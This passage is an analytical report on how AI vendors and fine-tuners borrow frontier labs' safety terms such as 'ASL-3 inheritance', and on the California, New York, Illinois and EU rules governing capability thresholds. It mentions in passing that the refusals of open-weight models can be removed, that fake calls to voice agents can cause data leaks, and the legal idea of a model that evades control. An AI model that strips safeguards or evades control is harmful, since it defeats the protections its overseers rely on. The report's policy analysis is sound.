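OpenAI relied on such a partial transfer for its moderation models. It had added no biological or cybersecurity data, so it determined that the earlier findings still applied and did not repeat the worst-case tests.

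Suppose a dangerous model would score 40 on some biology test, a base model scores 20, and the developer's worst-case version scores 32. Someone who fine-tunes the base model on cookery recipes might raise its score to 21, well within the range the developer explored. A biotechnology company with ten years of private laboratory records might raise it past 32, and the developer's result would then be of little use in judging the new model. The developer's test therefore gives a rough ceiling only for weaker or unrelated fine-tuning.

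The argument requires that the base model's developer did worst-case tests and that the fine-tuner knows what is in the new training data. These conditions are often not met. Meta, for example, did not do worst-case tests for its CWM coding model. Erfan and colleagues found a named dataset for only 39% of the models they examined, and nobody can rule out biology content in "an unknown dataset".

The three cards with threshold findings compare as follows:

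| Part | gpt-oss | gpt-oss-safeguard | Arvi-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named harm | Biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Biology and cybersecurity, by reference to gpt-oss | OpenAI's list |
| Testable level | High, with expert scores as guides | The same, by reference | OpenAI's level |
| Reported test | Default and worst-case versions | New tests of refusals, none for High | OpenAI's results |
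| Safeguard | Refusal training, filtered training data | Refusals, weaker in places | OpenAI's description |
| Consequence | Safeguards due at High | None of its own | OpenAI's wording |
| Outside check | Three reviewers, plus SecureBio's tests | None reported | OpenAI's reviewers |

The safeguards for gpt-oss are the weakest part of its column, since the refusals can be removed and the data filtering may not have achieved much. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half, but gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model without that reduction. Filtering may still be useful for open models, since Casper and colleagues report better results from other attempts, especially when developers removed whole fields of knowledge.

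A fine-tuner without the money for expert biology tests can still publish a useful model card. The card could link to the base model's hazard tests, describe the added data, and give scores on a public refusal test before and after fine-tuning. It could also list which of the original developer's protections no longer apply. OpenAI's report on its moderation models covers most of this in nine pages.

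## Safety levels on the websites of vendors and consultancies

Vendors that call a lab's model over the internet keep the lab's filters, so they have more reason than fine-tuners to borrow its safety vocabulary. Some now use that vocabulary in their marketing, where it reaches clinic managers and estate agents who will probably never read a lab's policy.

### A phone agent that "inherits" ASL-3

CallSphere sells AI agents that answer the phone for clinics, estate agents, salons and other businesses. In its guide for buyers dated 11 April, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3.1* (2026), the company wrote that voice vendors building on Anthropic "inherit ASL-3 deployment standards by default". The cheapest plan listed on the same page, at $149 a month for 2,000 interactions, includes "ASL-3 inheritance via vendor stack". A later copy of the guide, signed by the company's founder, Sagar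 Shankaran, keeps the main claim.

CallSphere says a vendor inherits guardrails it cannot disable, protection of the model's weights, and test results it can cite in its own audit.

The guardrails are the strongest part of the claim. If a caller asks a phone agent running on a Claude model under ASL-3 for help growing a dangerous virus, Anthropic's classifiers check the exchange regardless of what the vendor has done. Only Anthropic can grant an exemption. But CallSphere also says it inherits refusals on child safety and manipulation, which do not come from ASL-3. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Even a refusal to discuss weapons isn't a sign of ASL-3, because Anthropic already trained its models to refuse such requests under ASL-2, as *Activating ASL3 protections* explains.

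Anthropic also protects the model's weights, but this does little for CallSphere's customers. CallSphere never holds the weights, and their theft would make the world more dangerous but would not affect the clinic's phone line. Anthropic publishes the test results, so anyone can cite them, including a vendor that has never used Claude.

"By default" is also too broad, because Anthropic applies ASL-3 to only some Claude models. CallSphere partly acknowledges this with the phrase "relevant Claude models", but doesn't name the model it uses. It has a good reason to choose a small, fast one, since it aims to have its voice agent speaking within 1.4 seconds. Small models are also less likely to have reached the threshold that calls for ASL-3.

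CallSphere misdates two changes to Anthropic's policy. It says version 3.0, from February 2026, added a weapons threshold for state programmes and split the threshold for automated AI research in two. Anthropic made both changes in version 2.1, in March 2025. CallSphere links to version 3.1, which has a changelog entry for version 2.1.

### Following one phone call

Further down the same page, CallSphere says it uses OpenAI's Realtime service for live calls, so Claude may not handle them at all. For work that can wait, it runs its own copy of Whisper, a speech recognition model, with a hosted language model that it doesn't name. Claude could be that hosted model, or one of several that CallSphere switches between.

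| Part of the service | Who controls it | Does ASL-3 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Live conversation | OpenAI's service, set up by CallSphere | No |
| Transcription with Whisper | CallSphere | No |
| Later work by a hosted model | A supplier that CallSphere doesn't name | Only if it is a Claude model under ASL-3 |
| Looking up patients, booking appointments | CallSphere and its customer | No |
| Recordings and transcripts | CallSphere, its suppliers and its customer | No |
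| Passing a caller to a human | CallSphere and its customer | No |

OpenAI's own safeguards give the live conversation some protection, but they aren't ASL-3 safeguards. A buyer who wants to know about them has to read OpenAI's policy.

A buyer would learn little from the label even if it did apply, as CallSphere's service for crisis lines shows. CallSphere's *Mental Health Crisis Lines with AI Voice Agents* describes an agent, running on an OpenAI voice model, that greets callers, asks standard screening questions about suicide and transfers them to a counsellor. CallSphere instructs the agent never to diagnose, never to tell callers that they are fine, and never to hang up before a human has joined. The agent also has no software tool for diagnosing or prescribing, which is a stronger safeguard than an instruction.

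CallSphere aims to transfer anyone at immediate risk within 30 seconds. Its system pages up to seven counsellors in turn and gives each one 120 seconds to answer, so one missed page takes four times as long as the target and seven take 14 minutes. For these callers, CallSphere also plans to bring in 988, the American suicide and crisis line, at the same time as the first page, so much depends on whether that connection works. A clinic can check this by timing a few test calls. ASL-3 has no bearing on these transfers because it concerns catastrophic misuse.

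CallSphere argues that ASL-3 matters for voice agents because agents that take bookings and payments "sit closer to agentic risks the RSP targets", but these agents are still far from those risks. Anthropic's policy addresses AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and could sabotage something important enough to make a global catastrophe more likely. Anthropic expects to find such systems mainly inside major AI companies.

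The more ordinary danger is an agent with too many permissions. In a note for the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, Kriplani described how fake calls made with another vendor's voice agents could lead to data leaks and unauthorised actions. Kriplani advised developers to limit what agents can do and to require human approval for high-risk or high-volume tasks, steps that only the vendor and its customer can take.

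### Inheritance in ordinary security audits

"Inherit" has a legitimate meaning in computer security, which CallSphere may have had in mind. A start-up that rents servers from Amazon inherits Amazon's physical security, so it doesn't need to put its own guards on the data centre. Auditors can accept that Amazon handles physical security and examine how the start-up handles everything else.

This works because the audit report lists which controls belong to the supplier and which the customer has to operate for the supplier's controls to work. An independent auditor has usually also examined the supplier. If the start-up moves half of its data to another host, the old arrangement no longer covers that half, and a competent auditor will ask about it.

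CallSphere has the beginnings of such a list. It sensibly advises companies to record which model providers and versions they use, add their own adversarial testing, and keep an exit plan for each provider. The phrase "ASL-3 inheritance via vendor stack" includes none of this information. If CallSphere published its own record, with the share of calls that each model handles, a buyer could see how much of its service the inheritance covers.

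The ASL-3 item in the price list has two of the six parts of a working threshold, a named harm and a safeguard, and both are Anthropic's. CallSphere doesn't set a level for its own product, report a test against one, or say what it would stop selling if Anthropic's protections failed or no longer applied. It also doesn't mention any outside check of the claim.

### The same company on a better day

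CallSphere's *Genuine Brake or Sophisticated PR?* (2026), another post from the same month, is far more careful. It tells buyers that Anthropic's policy has nothing to do with whether Claude will invent a wrong appointment time, and that "day-to-day safety is on you and your guardrails". The company treats the labs' policies as information about its suppliers and says they do not replace its own controls. The post makes one serious error in describing ASL-3 security as meant to resist state-level attackers for a time. Anthropic designed it to resist sophisticated non-state attackers.

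A third post, CallSphere's *Google AI Principles 2026*, borrows from Google. It explains that Google has a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation, and that customers of Google's cloud service "inherit some safeguards". CallSphere also applies the idea to its own work. It says it tests its 37 agents for manipulation before release and passes callers in medical or financial distress to humans, and its most expensive plan includes a "manipulation-resistance audit". The company gives no results and doesn't name the auditor. Still, a pushy phone agent is a real risk to a salon's customers, so this borrowing is much more useful than the one from Anthropic. It is also the closest example on these pages of the hopeful theory that talk can lead to action.

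CallSphere's *AI Agent Safety Levels* proposes its own scale of five levels of independence for an agent, depending on how risky each action is. For example, an agent needs little oversight to tell a caller the opening hours, but a lot to approve a $50,000 insurance claim. These levels are unrelated to Anthropic's, but a buyer who sees both on the same website could easily miss that.

CallSphere probably assembled these pages from a template, perhaps automatically, which may explain why it is so careful in one place and so loose in another. The posts about Anthropic and Google share a long passage on serving costs, with only the title of the post changed. In the Anthropic post, CallSphere answers a question about compliance and data isolation with a timetable for installing the product. The same timetable appears in the Google post under a question about the first week, where it makes sense.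 If the pages did come from a template, the phrase "ASL-3" may have filled a slot in a price list without anyone deciding that the company should claim it.

### Explaining a level, citing one and claiming one

Companies use these terms online to explain what a level means, to cite the level of a supplier's model, or to claim a level for their own product. Only the last is a statement about the company itself, but readers can easily mistake one use for another.

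The best explanation here is *AI Safety Levels (ASL) Explained*, published in June 2026 by Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy in Michigan. The consultancy tells people who write policy or buy AI systems that ASLs are one company's voluntary framework and "not a shared standard", and that anyone who calls a model ASL-3 is using Anthropic's vocabulary. It recommends recording the level as one fact about a supplier, alongside the buyer's own controls. It also warns that a safety level does not describe how a company handles customers' data, which is what CallSphere's buyers most need to know.

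Even this guide is out of date on ASL-4. Tech Jacks Solutions presents ASL-4 as a defined level that requires a safety case about misalignment and protection of the model's weights against states. It expects a model that could help create novel weapons to trigger the level. Anthropic had dropped the ASL-4 standards four months earlier, so a buyer who followed the guide would be waiting for an announcement that Anthropic no longer plans to make.

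Explanations can contradict each other on simple facts. CallSphere wrote in April 2026 that every public Claude model, including Opus 4.6, was at ASL-3. EgoistAI's *What Version 3.1 Actually Means*, which discusses the same version of the policy, puts every current Claude model, including Opus 4.6, at ASL-2. EgoistAI is almost certainly wrong, because Anthropic had been running its strongest models under ASL-3 for nearly a year. CallSphere's claim that every public model was at ASL-3 is also doubtful, because Anthropic decides the level model by model.

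An anonymous website called Safety Levels AI publishes the *AI Governance & Regulatory Compliance Resource*, a competent survey of rating systems, from the EU's risk tiers to American classes of medical device. The survey correctly warns that one developer's level may not correspond to any level at another. Above it, the site advertises 11 American trademark applications and a portfolio of 143 domains, including SafeguardsAI.com, CertifiedML.com and HumanOversight.com. The owner presumably expects companies to pay for the use of these words.

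| Page | Use of the term | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Tech Jacks Solutions | Explains | Treats ASL-4 as still defined |
| EgoistAI | Explains | Puts Opus 4.6 at the wrong level |
| Safety Levels AI | Explains, beside an advertisement for domains | Anonymous |
| CallSphere, *Genuine Brake or Sophisticated PR?* | Cites a supplier's level | Overstates the security standard |
| CallSphere's price list | Comes close to claiming a level | Covers at most part of the service |

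None of these companies claims to have assessed its own product and found it to be ASL-3, though CallSphere's price list comes close. A search of model cards also found no self-assigned levels. These few pages were chosen because they use the terms, so they show that the pattern exists but not how common it is. Estimating that properly would require a random sample of vendors' websites, most of which might not mention safety levels at all.

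### Five stages credited to DeepMind

Vendors can also misreport the source of the terms they borrow. MindStudio sells a platform for building AI workflows. Its *What Is the AGI Deployment Framework?* describes a five-stage plan and attributes it to Google DeepMind and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. The stages run from narrow AI to artificial general intelligence, and each one supposedly triggers mandatory safeguards. At Stage 3, for example, independent parties must attack the system to find its weaknesses, and researchers must audit how it reaches its conclusions.

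The attribution doesn't match DeepMind's safety policy. Google's Frontier Safety Framework has no five-stage ladder. It sets Critical Capability Levels separately for each kind of danger, so a model can reach one for cyberattacks and none for biology. Hassabis's July 2026 proposal was for an institution. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes an American-led body, modelled on the one that polices Wall Street brokers, which would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (Deutscher, 2026) also presents it as a standards body.

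MindStudio may have merged several documents. It refers to a technical paper on safety and security without giving a date, and the DeepMind Institute, the lab's site for essays, lists an essay called "A framework for frontier AI and the dawning of a new age". The five stages could conceivably come from somewhere in DeepMind's large output, but they are probably wrong as a description of rules DeepMind has adopted.

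The mistake matters because MindStudio places most commercial AI, including the language models that companies use for drafting and search, in Stage 1, where the safety burden is "relatively low". Under Google's actual framework, a model that drafts emails can also need safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. MindStudio also lists, as an open question about DeepMind's framework, how to classify a system that passes a threshold on one task and falls short on another. That problem comes from having a single ladder, and Google's separate levels largely avoid it.

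Later in the article, MindStudio suggests that buyers ask vendors which dangerous capability thresholds they have tested a model against. It then recommends its own platform, which gives access to more than 200 models, but does not answer the question for any of them.

### What buyers' checklists ask for

Customer pressure could explain why vendors adopt the labs' terms, but two tools for people who buy AI products contain no questions about those terms.

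EFROS's *US AI Vendor Governance Index*, from May 2026, scores vendors on 12 criteria, including SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001, where a vendor stores data, whether customers can keep their data out of training, and whether a vendor will sign the contract that American health privacy law requires of companies handling patient records. Safety levels and capability thresholds aren't among the criteria. Abridge, which writes up doctors' consultations, ranks first with 87 points. Anthropic's Claude gets 58 and a C, with no credit for ASL-3. The choice of criteria is more informative than the scores, which buyers should check individually before relying on them, because EFROS sells governance audits and advertises an index of 20 vendors but lists 30.

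TrustAtlas' *Procurement Pack* for the coding start-up Magic has no field for Magic's threshold policy, and marks the company "No / not disclosed" for safety testing and red-teaming. Those marks may be fair, since Magic hasn't published any dangerous-capability results, but a rival with no threshold policy would get the same ones.

A supplier's safety level would fit best under the last of TrustAtlas's 12 questions for vendors, which asks them to list the models they depend on and explain how they limit the risks from those models. Dependence on suppliers counts for 2% of the overall score, so a vendor could gain at most two points out of 100 by writing "ASL-3" there. Data handling counts for 25%.

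Other questionnaires, particularly those from banks and governments, may well ask about frontier frameworks. But this limited evidence suggests that buyers aren't forcing vendors to use the labs' vocabulary. Imitation and the hope of attracting readers explain CallSphere's page better than customer pressure does.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, divides responsibility much as the table of CallSphere's service does. It has separate guidelines for companies that train models, such as *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), and for those that build products on them. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* calls for independent assessments at least once a year, so a vendor that builds on a carefully audited model still needs its own audit.

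### What an auditor verifies

SOC 2 is a report by an independent accounting firm on how a company protects its customers' data. A Type I report covers the design of the company's controls on a single date. For a Type II report, which most large buyers prefer, the auditor checks whether the controls worked over a period of months. If a vendor's rule is to close departing employees' accounts within a day, for example, the auditor might check 25 departures from the past year, find that two accounts stayed open for a week, and list both in the report.

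ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A certification body checks whether a company has assigned responsibility for AI risks, assesses those risks and their effects on people, acts on what it finds, and reviews its own performance. Auditors return regularly, and the company can lose its certificate.

| | SOC 2 Type II | ISO/IEC 42001 | "ASL-3 inheritance" |
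|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the vendor | An accounting firm | A certification body | Nobody |
| What they examine | Whether data controls worked over time | Whether the vendor manages AI risks systematically | Nothing |
| What a buyer can ask for | A report that lists failures | A certificate that states its scope | Anthropic's publications about Anthropic |
| What it leaves out | Whether the agent gives correct answers | Whether a particular model is safe | Most of the vendor's service |

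These audits have limits. The vendor pays the auditor and has a large say in what the audit covers, and a company with a clean audit can still sell a bad phone agent. Vendors also blur the terms. CallSphere writes "HIPAA + SOC 2" in one place and "HIPAA + SOC 2 aligned" in another, and "aligned" could mean that no audit has taken place. A buyer can find out by asking for the audit report, but no equivalent document exists for a vendor's ASL claim.

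Anthropic couldn't supply one either. It commissions an outside review about once a year, but the review covers whether the company followed its own procedures, "not substantive outcomes". It has to obtain a full external review of a Risk Report only in certain cases, mainly when the report covers a model past the company's threshold for automated AI research and omits important information. Anthropic notes that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of review.

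A standard for AI agents may suit buyers of phone agents better than either audit. ElevenLabs, another voice company, says in its *Safety framework for AI voice agents* that it meets ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, which requires agents to withstand simulated attacks by independent evaluators every quarter. This is also a vendor describing itself on its own website, but the claim concerns the product on sale and names an outside check that a buyer can ask to see.

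CallSphere could make its claim accurate in two sentences by naming the Claude model it uses, the tasks that model performs, and the protections Anthropic applies to it. An auditor could estimate from Anthropic's invoices how much of the work the model does. If Claude only writes summaries after the caller has hung up, the accurate claim would be much less impressive in a price list.

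## Laws, regulatory filings and statements to investors

A vendor takes on no new legal duty by writing "ASL-3" in a price list. Since 2025, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have turned the main ideas of the labs' voluntary policies into rules for the largest developers, though without the labs' brand names. California's law refers to "thresholds" and the EU's code to "systemic risk tiers", and neither sorts models into ASLs. Most of these rules apply only above a size that few small developers will reach.

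### California's threshold clause

The legislative findings in California's *SB 53* (2025) state that the major developers had already established safety frameworks voluntarily, but that reporting was too uneven to protect the public. Under the law, in force since January 2026, every large developer must publish a framework that describes how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk".

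Legislators themselves defined a catastrophe as a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

The laws let each company set its own capability threshold. One developer could set it at a model that helps a science undergraduate make a weapon, another at a model that replaces a specialist, and both would comply. An analysis for the California State Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

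The bigger change is that a large developer now has to comply with its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the rule covers, but violations used to carry no penalty. The developer can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

This gives companies a reason to be vague. A promise to run hazard tests "as appropriate" is nearly impossible to break, unlike a promise to run them every three months. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that five large developers published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that the frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds.

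### Which developers fall outside

SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as a developer that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

| Developer | Main duties under SB 53 | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| No model above 10²⁶ operations | None | None |
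| A model above 10²⁶, revenue of $500 million or less | A basic report with each release, incident reports, no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | None in the penalty clause |
| A model above 10²⁶, revenue above $500 million | All of these, plus a framework with thresholds and summaries of risk assessments | $1 million per violation |

The basic report covers details such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, but it does not have to mention a hazard test. A start-up with $400 million in revenue could therefore release a model as capable as OpenAI's best without stating a threshold.

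Few small developers reach even the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Sarvam 30B activates 2.4 billion parameters at a time. If Sarvam AI had trained it on 20 trillion tokens, a generous guess, the total would be 6 × 2.4 billion × 20 trillion, or about 2.9 × 10²³ operations, which is roughly 1/350 of the threshold.

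Spending can also be used to check whether a model reaches the cut-off. If a rented chip costs $2 an hour and does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a dollar buys about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations, and training a model at the cut-off costs about $140 million. Magic's larger run, at about $4 million, comes to around 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The price and speed are assumptions, but that estimate would have to be about 35 times too low for the run to reach the cut-off.

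Naver's revenue is far above $500 million, but that matters only if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Whether Cohere and G42 are covered would also depend on their training compute. Companies rarely publish this figure, so outsiders often have to guess who is covered.

Fine-tuners seem to fall outside the law. The 10²⁶ total includes computing used for the original training and later modifications, so a few hours of fine-tuning on a huge open-weight model could produce something that counts as a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing that person has used or intends to use, so someone who contributes only the last few hours does not meet it. Vendors such as CallSphere, which call another company's model over the internet, are even further from meeting it.

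California's legislators deliberately left small companies out of SB 53 to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but they also wrote that these companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require more legislation. That may happen soon. Magic reported matching a leading open model with about a fiftieth of the computing. If someone did the same for a model that took 10²⁶ operations, the new model would take 2 × 10²⁴ operations and cost less than $3 million at the prices above, and SB 53 would not apply. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the law's definitions.

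### New York, Illinois and Congress

Governor Gavin Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, credits the law with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The report describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government the power to check their claims.

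New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same cut-offs of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million. Developers above both must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, and later violations can bring larger ones.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). This is a considerable addition because, of the six parts of a working threshold, voluntary policies most often lack the outside check. But this law too applies only to large developers.

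*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, sets out the thresholds in a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, which differ from those in California's law. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to produce transparency and incident reports. A developer would count as "large" if it had at least $50 million in revenue and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months, and it would then have to publish a framework and undergo an annual audit. A lab with $60 million in sales and $1.5 billion in such spending would be large under this bill but not under California's law. A bootstrapped company with six employees would fall outside both.

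*The FRONTIER Act*, as published by Rep. Trahan's office, closely follows California's wording in its definition of catastrophic risk, but its penalties differ. The office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million per violation per day. The very largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside body to judge whether their frameworks reduce catastrophic risk to acceptable levels.

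### Measure 4.1 of the European code

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each signatory with such a model to adopt a Safety and Security Framework.

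The threshold clause in Measure 4.1, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires the provider to define measurable tiers for each major risk, based on what a model can do. These must include "at least one systemic risk tier that has not been reached" by the model.

The last condition stops a provider from running out of thresholds just as its models become most dangerous. Suppose a provider has two tiers for cyberattacks, and its new model reaches the higher one. Before it can claim to follow the Code, the provider has to define a third tier, describe the safeguards that tier would require, and estimate when one of its models will reach it.

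Providers must add a safety margin, partly in case poor elicitation has made a model look weaker than it is. Under Measure 4.2, they may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must restrict, withhold or recall the model as necessary. The Code also provides for independent evaluators and detailed reports of test results. It comes closer than any other official text to including all six parts, which helps explain why METR could build a template from it.

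Providers still decide how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees the timing as the real constraint, because a provider that has set its risk tiers in advance cannot quietly relax them just before a launch. This constraint is useful only if someone compares the date the tiers were set with the launch date. The frameworks and test reports needed to check this go to the EU's AI Office, so customers may never see them.

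Small companies can give less detail in their reports and ask the AI Office for help with evaluations, but they still have to define measurable tiers if their model poses systemic risk. Very few will be in that position. The chapter's chairs wrote that they had drafted it assuming it would cover only 5 to 15 providers, and they urged the Commission to update the computing threshold before hundreds of models passed it.

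### What a signature on the Code shows

Twenty-six companies signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice early, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August. One version of the European Commission's list of signatories has 21 companies, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

| Signatories | Does the safety chapter apply? |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Very probably |
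| Mistral AI | Probably |
| Cohere, Domyn, IBM, ServiceNow | Hard to tell from outside |
| AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, WRITER | Probably not |

The right-hand column is an estimate. To reach 10²⁵ operations, a developer would have to train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 24 trillion tokens, or a 7-billion-parameter model on ten times as many. Most companies in the bottom row build smaller or more specialised models, such as the image generators for which Black Forest Labs and Bria AI are best known.

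These companies had ordinary reasons to sign. The Code's separate chapters on transparency and copyright concern all providers of general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, while companies that don't sign may face more requests for information. Signing may therefore save a small company a lot of paperwork.

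A provider with no systemic-risk model can also choose to sign the safety chapter, and the Commission then expects it to name the models to which it will apply the chapter. A small developer that did this would be borrowing substantially from the frontier labs, since it would have measurable tiers for a named product. But the public list of signatories gives only company names and, apart from the note about xAI, does not show which chapters each company signed. A buyer who sees "signatory of the EU Code of Practice" on a vendor's website therefore cannot conclude that the vendor has set any thresholds.

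The list of signatories also changes. An apparently earlier copy of the European Commission's page had 28 names. The shorter version omits eight of them, including Accexible, Lawise and Humane Technology, and adds AI Studio Delta. The Commission does not explain the changes beside the list. Signatories can withdraw at any time, and some of the eight may have turned out not to be model providers.

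The evidence that signing goes with greater openness is weak. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models on transparency. The 18 models from signatories averaged 27.6, compared with 26.3 for the rest. Signatories' models scored much higher on information about use and deployment, but lower on training data and computing. The other group probably contained more open-weight models, whose developers have to explain more. The scores don't measure safety, and most of the signatories' models came from the big companies.

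Mistral promised a safety framework at Seoul but had not published one by December 2025. If the safety chapter applies to Mistral, the Code requires a framework with tiers, and the AI Office could begin enforcing the underlying law in August 2026, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. But Mistral could satisfy the AI Office without publishing anything.

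### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The AI Act places its model duties on "providers". Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a fine-tuner becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If the fine-tuner cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ for any other.

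For example, OpenAI disclosed that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. A third of that is 700,000 hours, or about $1.4 million at $2 an hour. A small company that fine-tunes the model on eight H100s for a week uses 1,344 hours, about 1/520 of that threshold. It could do this every week for nearly ten years before its total reached 700,000 hours.

The rule is easy to apply and spares thousands of small companies pointless paperwork, but it is a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing, and a million dollars would buy only 500,000 hours at $2 an hour. An attacker would ignore the Act anyway, but a biotechnology company acting in good faith might add a dangerous ability for much less and still not count as the model's provider.

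Fine-tuners and vendors below the threshold can still have duties for the products they build. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) warns that downstream companies "cannot escape liability" because their supplier signed the Code. A vendor that claims to inherit a lab's safety level should not assume that it also inherits the lab's compliance. The *AI Governance & Regulatory Compliance Resource* calls the Act an "AI safety level system", a potentially confusing phrase because it makes legal duties sound like the labs' own ratings.

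### Frameworks and filings as statements

SB 53 exempts small developers, so their frameworks remain voluntary. Magic's coding trigger and Cohere's rule against regressions have the same legal status in California as before, unless the company responsible has crossed both cut-offs. xAI's framework is probably the closest to a regulatory one from outside the three original labs.

xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 requires that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests before release. This limit is more specific than those in most frameworks, and anyone with the list of requests could check it. But it measures refusals, so, like Cohere's rule against regressions, it would not detect an increase in dangerous knowledge. Measure 4.1 requires tiers based on capabilities, with behaviour as an optional addition, so this limit alone would not satisfy it.

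The clearest example of a capability threshold in a statement to investors is Anthropic's securities filing of 10 November 2026, in which the company reported meeting its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic had written the threshold for its own safety policy. Once the company reported meeting it in a filing, investors could rely on that statement, and those who lost money could try to sue if it was misleading.

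In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an opinion in the documents for a share offering is not false merely because it turns out wrong, but that it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. Anthropic based its conclusion partly on what it expected from future models, so its reasons matter as much as the conclusion. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court dismissed a claim based on a health insurer's statements about its compliance policies, because the statements were too generic for a reasonable investor to rely on.

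The Cigna ruling suggests that courts might treat borrowed safety language as too generic for investors to rely on. "We have policies aligned with leading safety frameworks" closely resembles what Cigna wrote about its compliance policies. Companies with cautious lawyers will tend to prefer such wording to a test score, so investors will learn less.

### Penalties for false claims

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers must also not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Only large developers can be fined for violations.

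The rule would not apply to Metanthropic, which reproduces OpenAI's safety review under its own name in its model card, or to a vendor that exaggerates its connection to ASL-3. As far as anyone can tell, neither has trained a model near the cut-off. Both are instead subject to older laws on fraud and deceptive advertising, which American authorities have used against several AI companies.

| Company | Claim about its AI | What the authority found or alleged | Penalty or payment |
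|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | Used clients' data to choose investments | It had not built this | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions | "First regulated AI financial advisor" | It could not support the claim | $175,000 |
| Presto Automation | Removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help | None |
| DoNotPay | Worked as a "robot lawyer" | It had not tested the service against human lawyers | $193,000 |
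| Workado | Detected AI-written text with 98% accuracy | 53% on general text | None |
| Pieces Technologies | Made fewer than one severe error in 100,000 | The figure was probably inaccurate | None |

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought the cases against Delphia, Global Predictions and Presto in 2024 and 2025. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, brought the cases against DoNotPay and Workado. The attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces, which sells software that summarises hospital records. Pieces denied wrongdoing.

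Founders of private start-ups can face criminal charges if they raise money on false claims. In April 2025 prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They allege that the founder raised more than $42 million by describing purchases as automated when contractors in the Philippines and elsewhere completed them by hand.

Otherwise, the penalties are small. The signalling calculation assumed that a false label brought in $200,000 and that getting caught cost $2 million. If getting caught cost only as much as Delphia's penalty, a false label would be profitable unless the chance of punishment was above 89%. Legal fees and lost customers raise the cost, perhaps by a lot, but a fine this size would not deter a vendor on its own.

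None of these cases concerned an ASL, a capability threshold or a claim to follow a frontier safety framework, and no well-known American case has. The closest example among small vendors is Pieces. It had published a precise safety figure for its own product, which the attorney general could investigate, and the settlement requires it to explain how it calculates such figures. A vendor that advertised "ASL-3 inheritance" would be harder to investigate, because an investigator would first have to establish what the vendor had promised.

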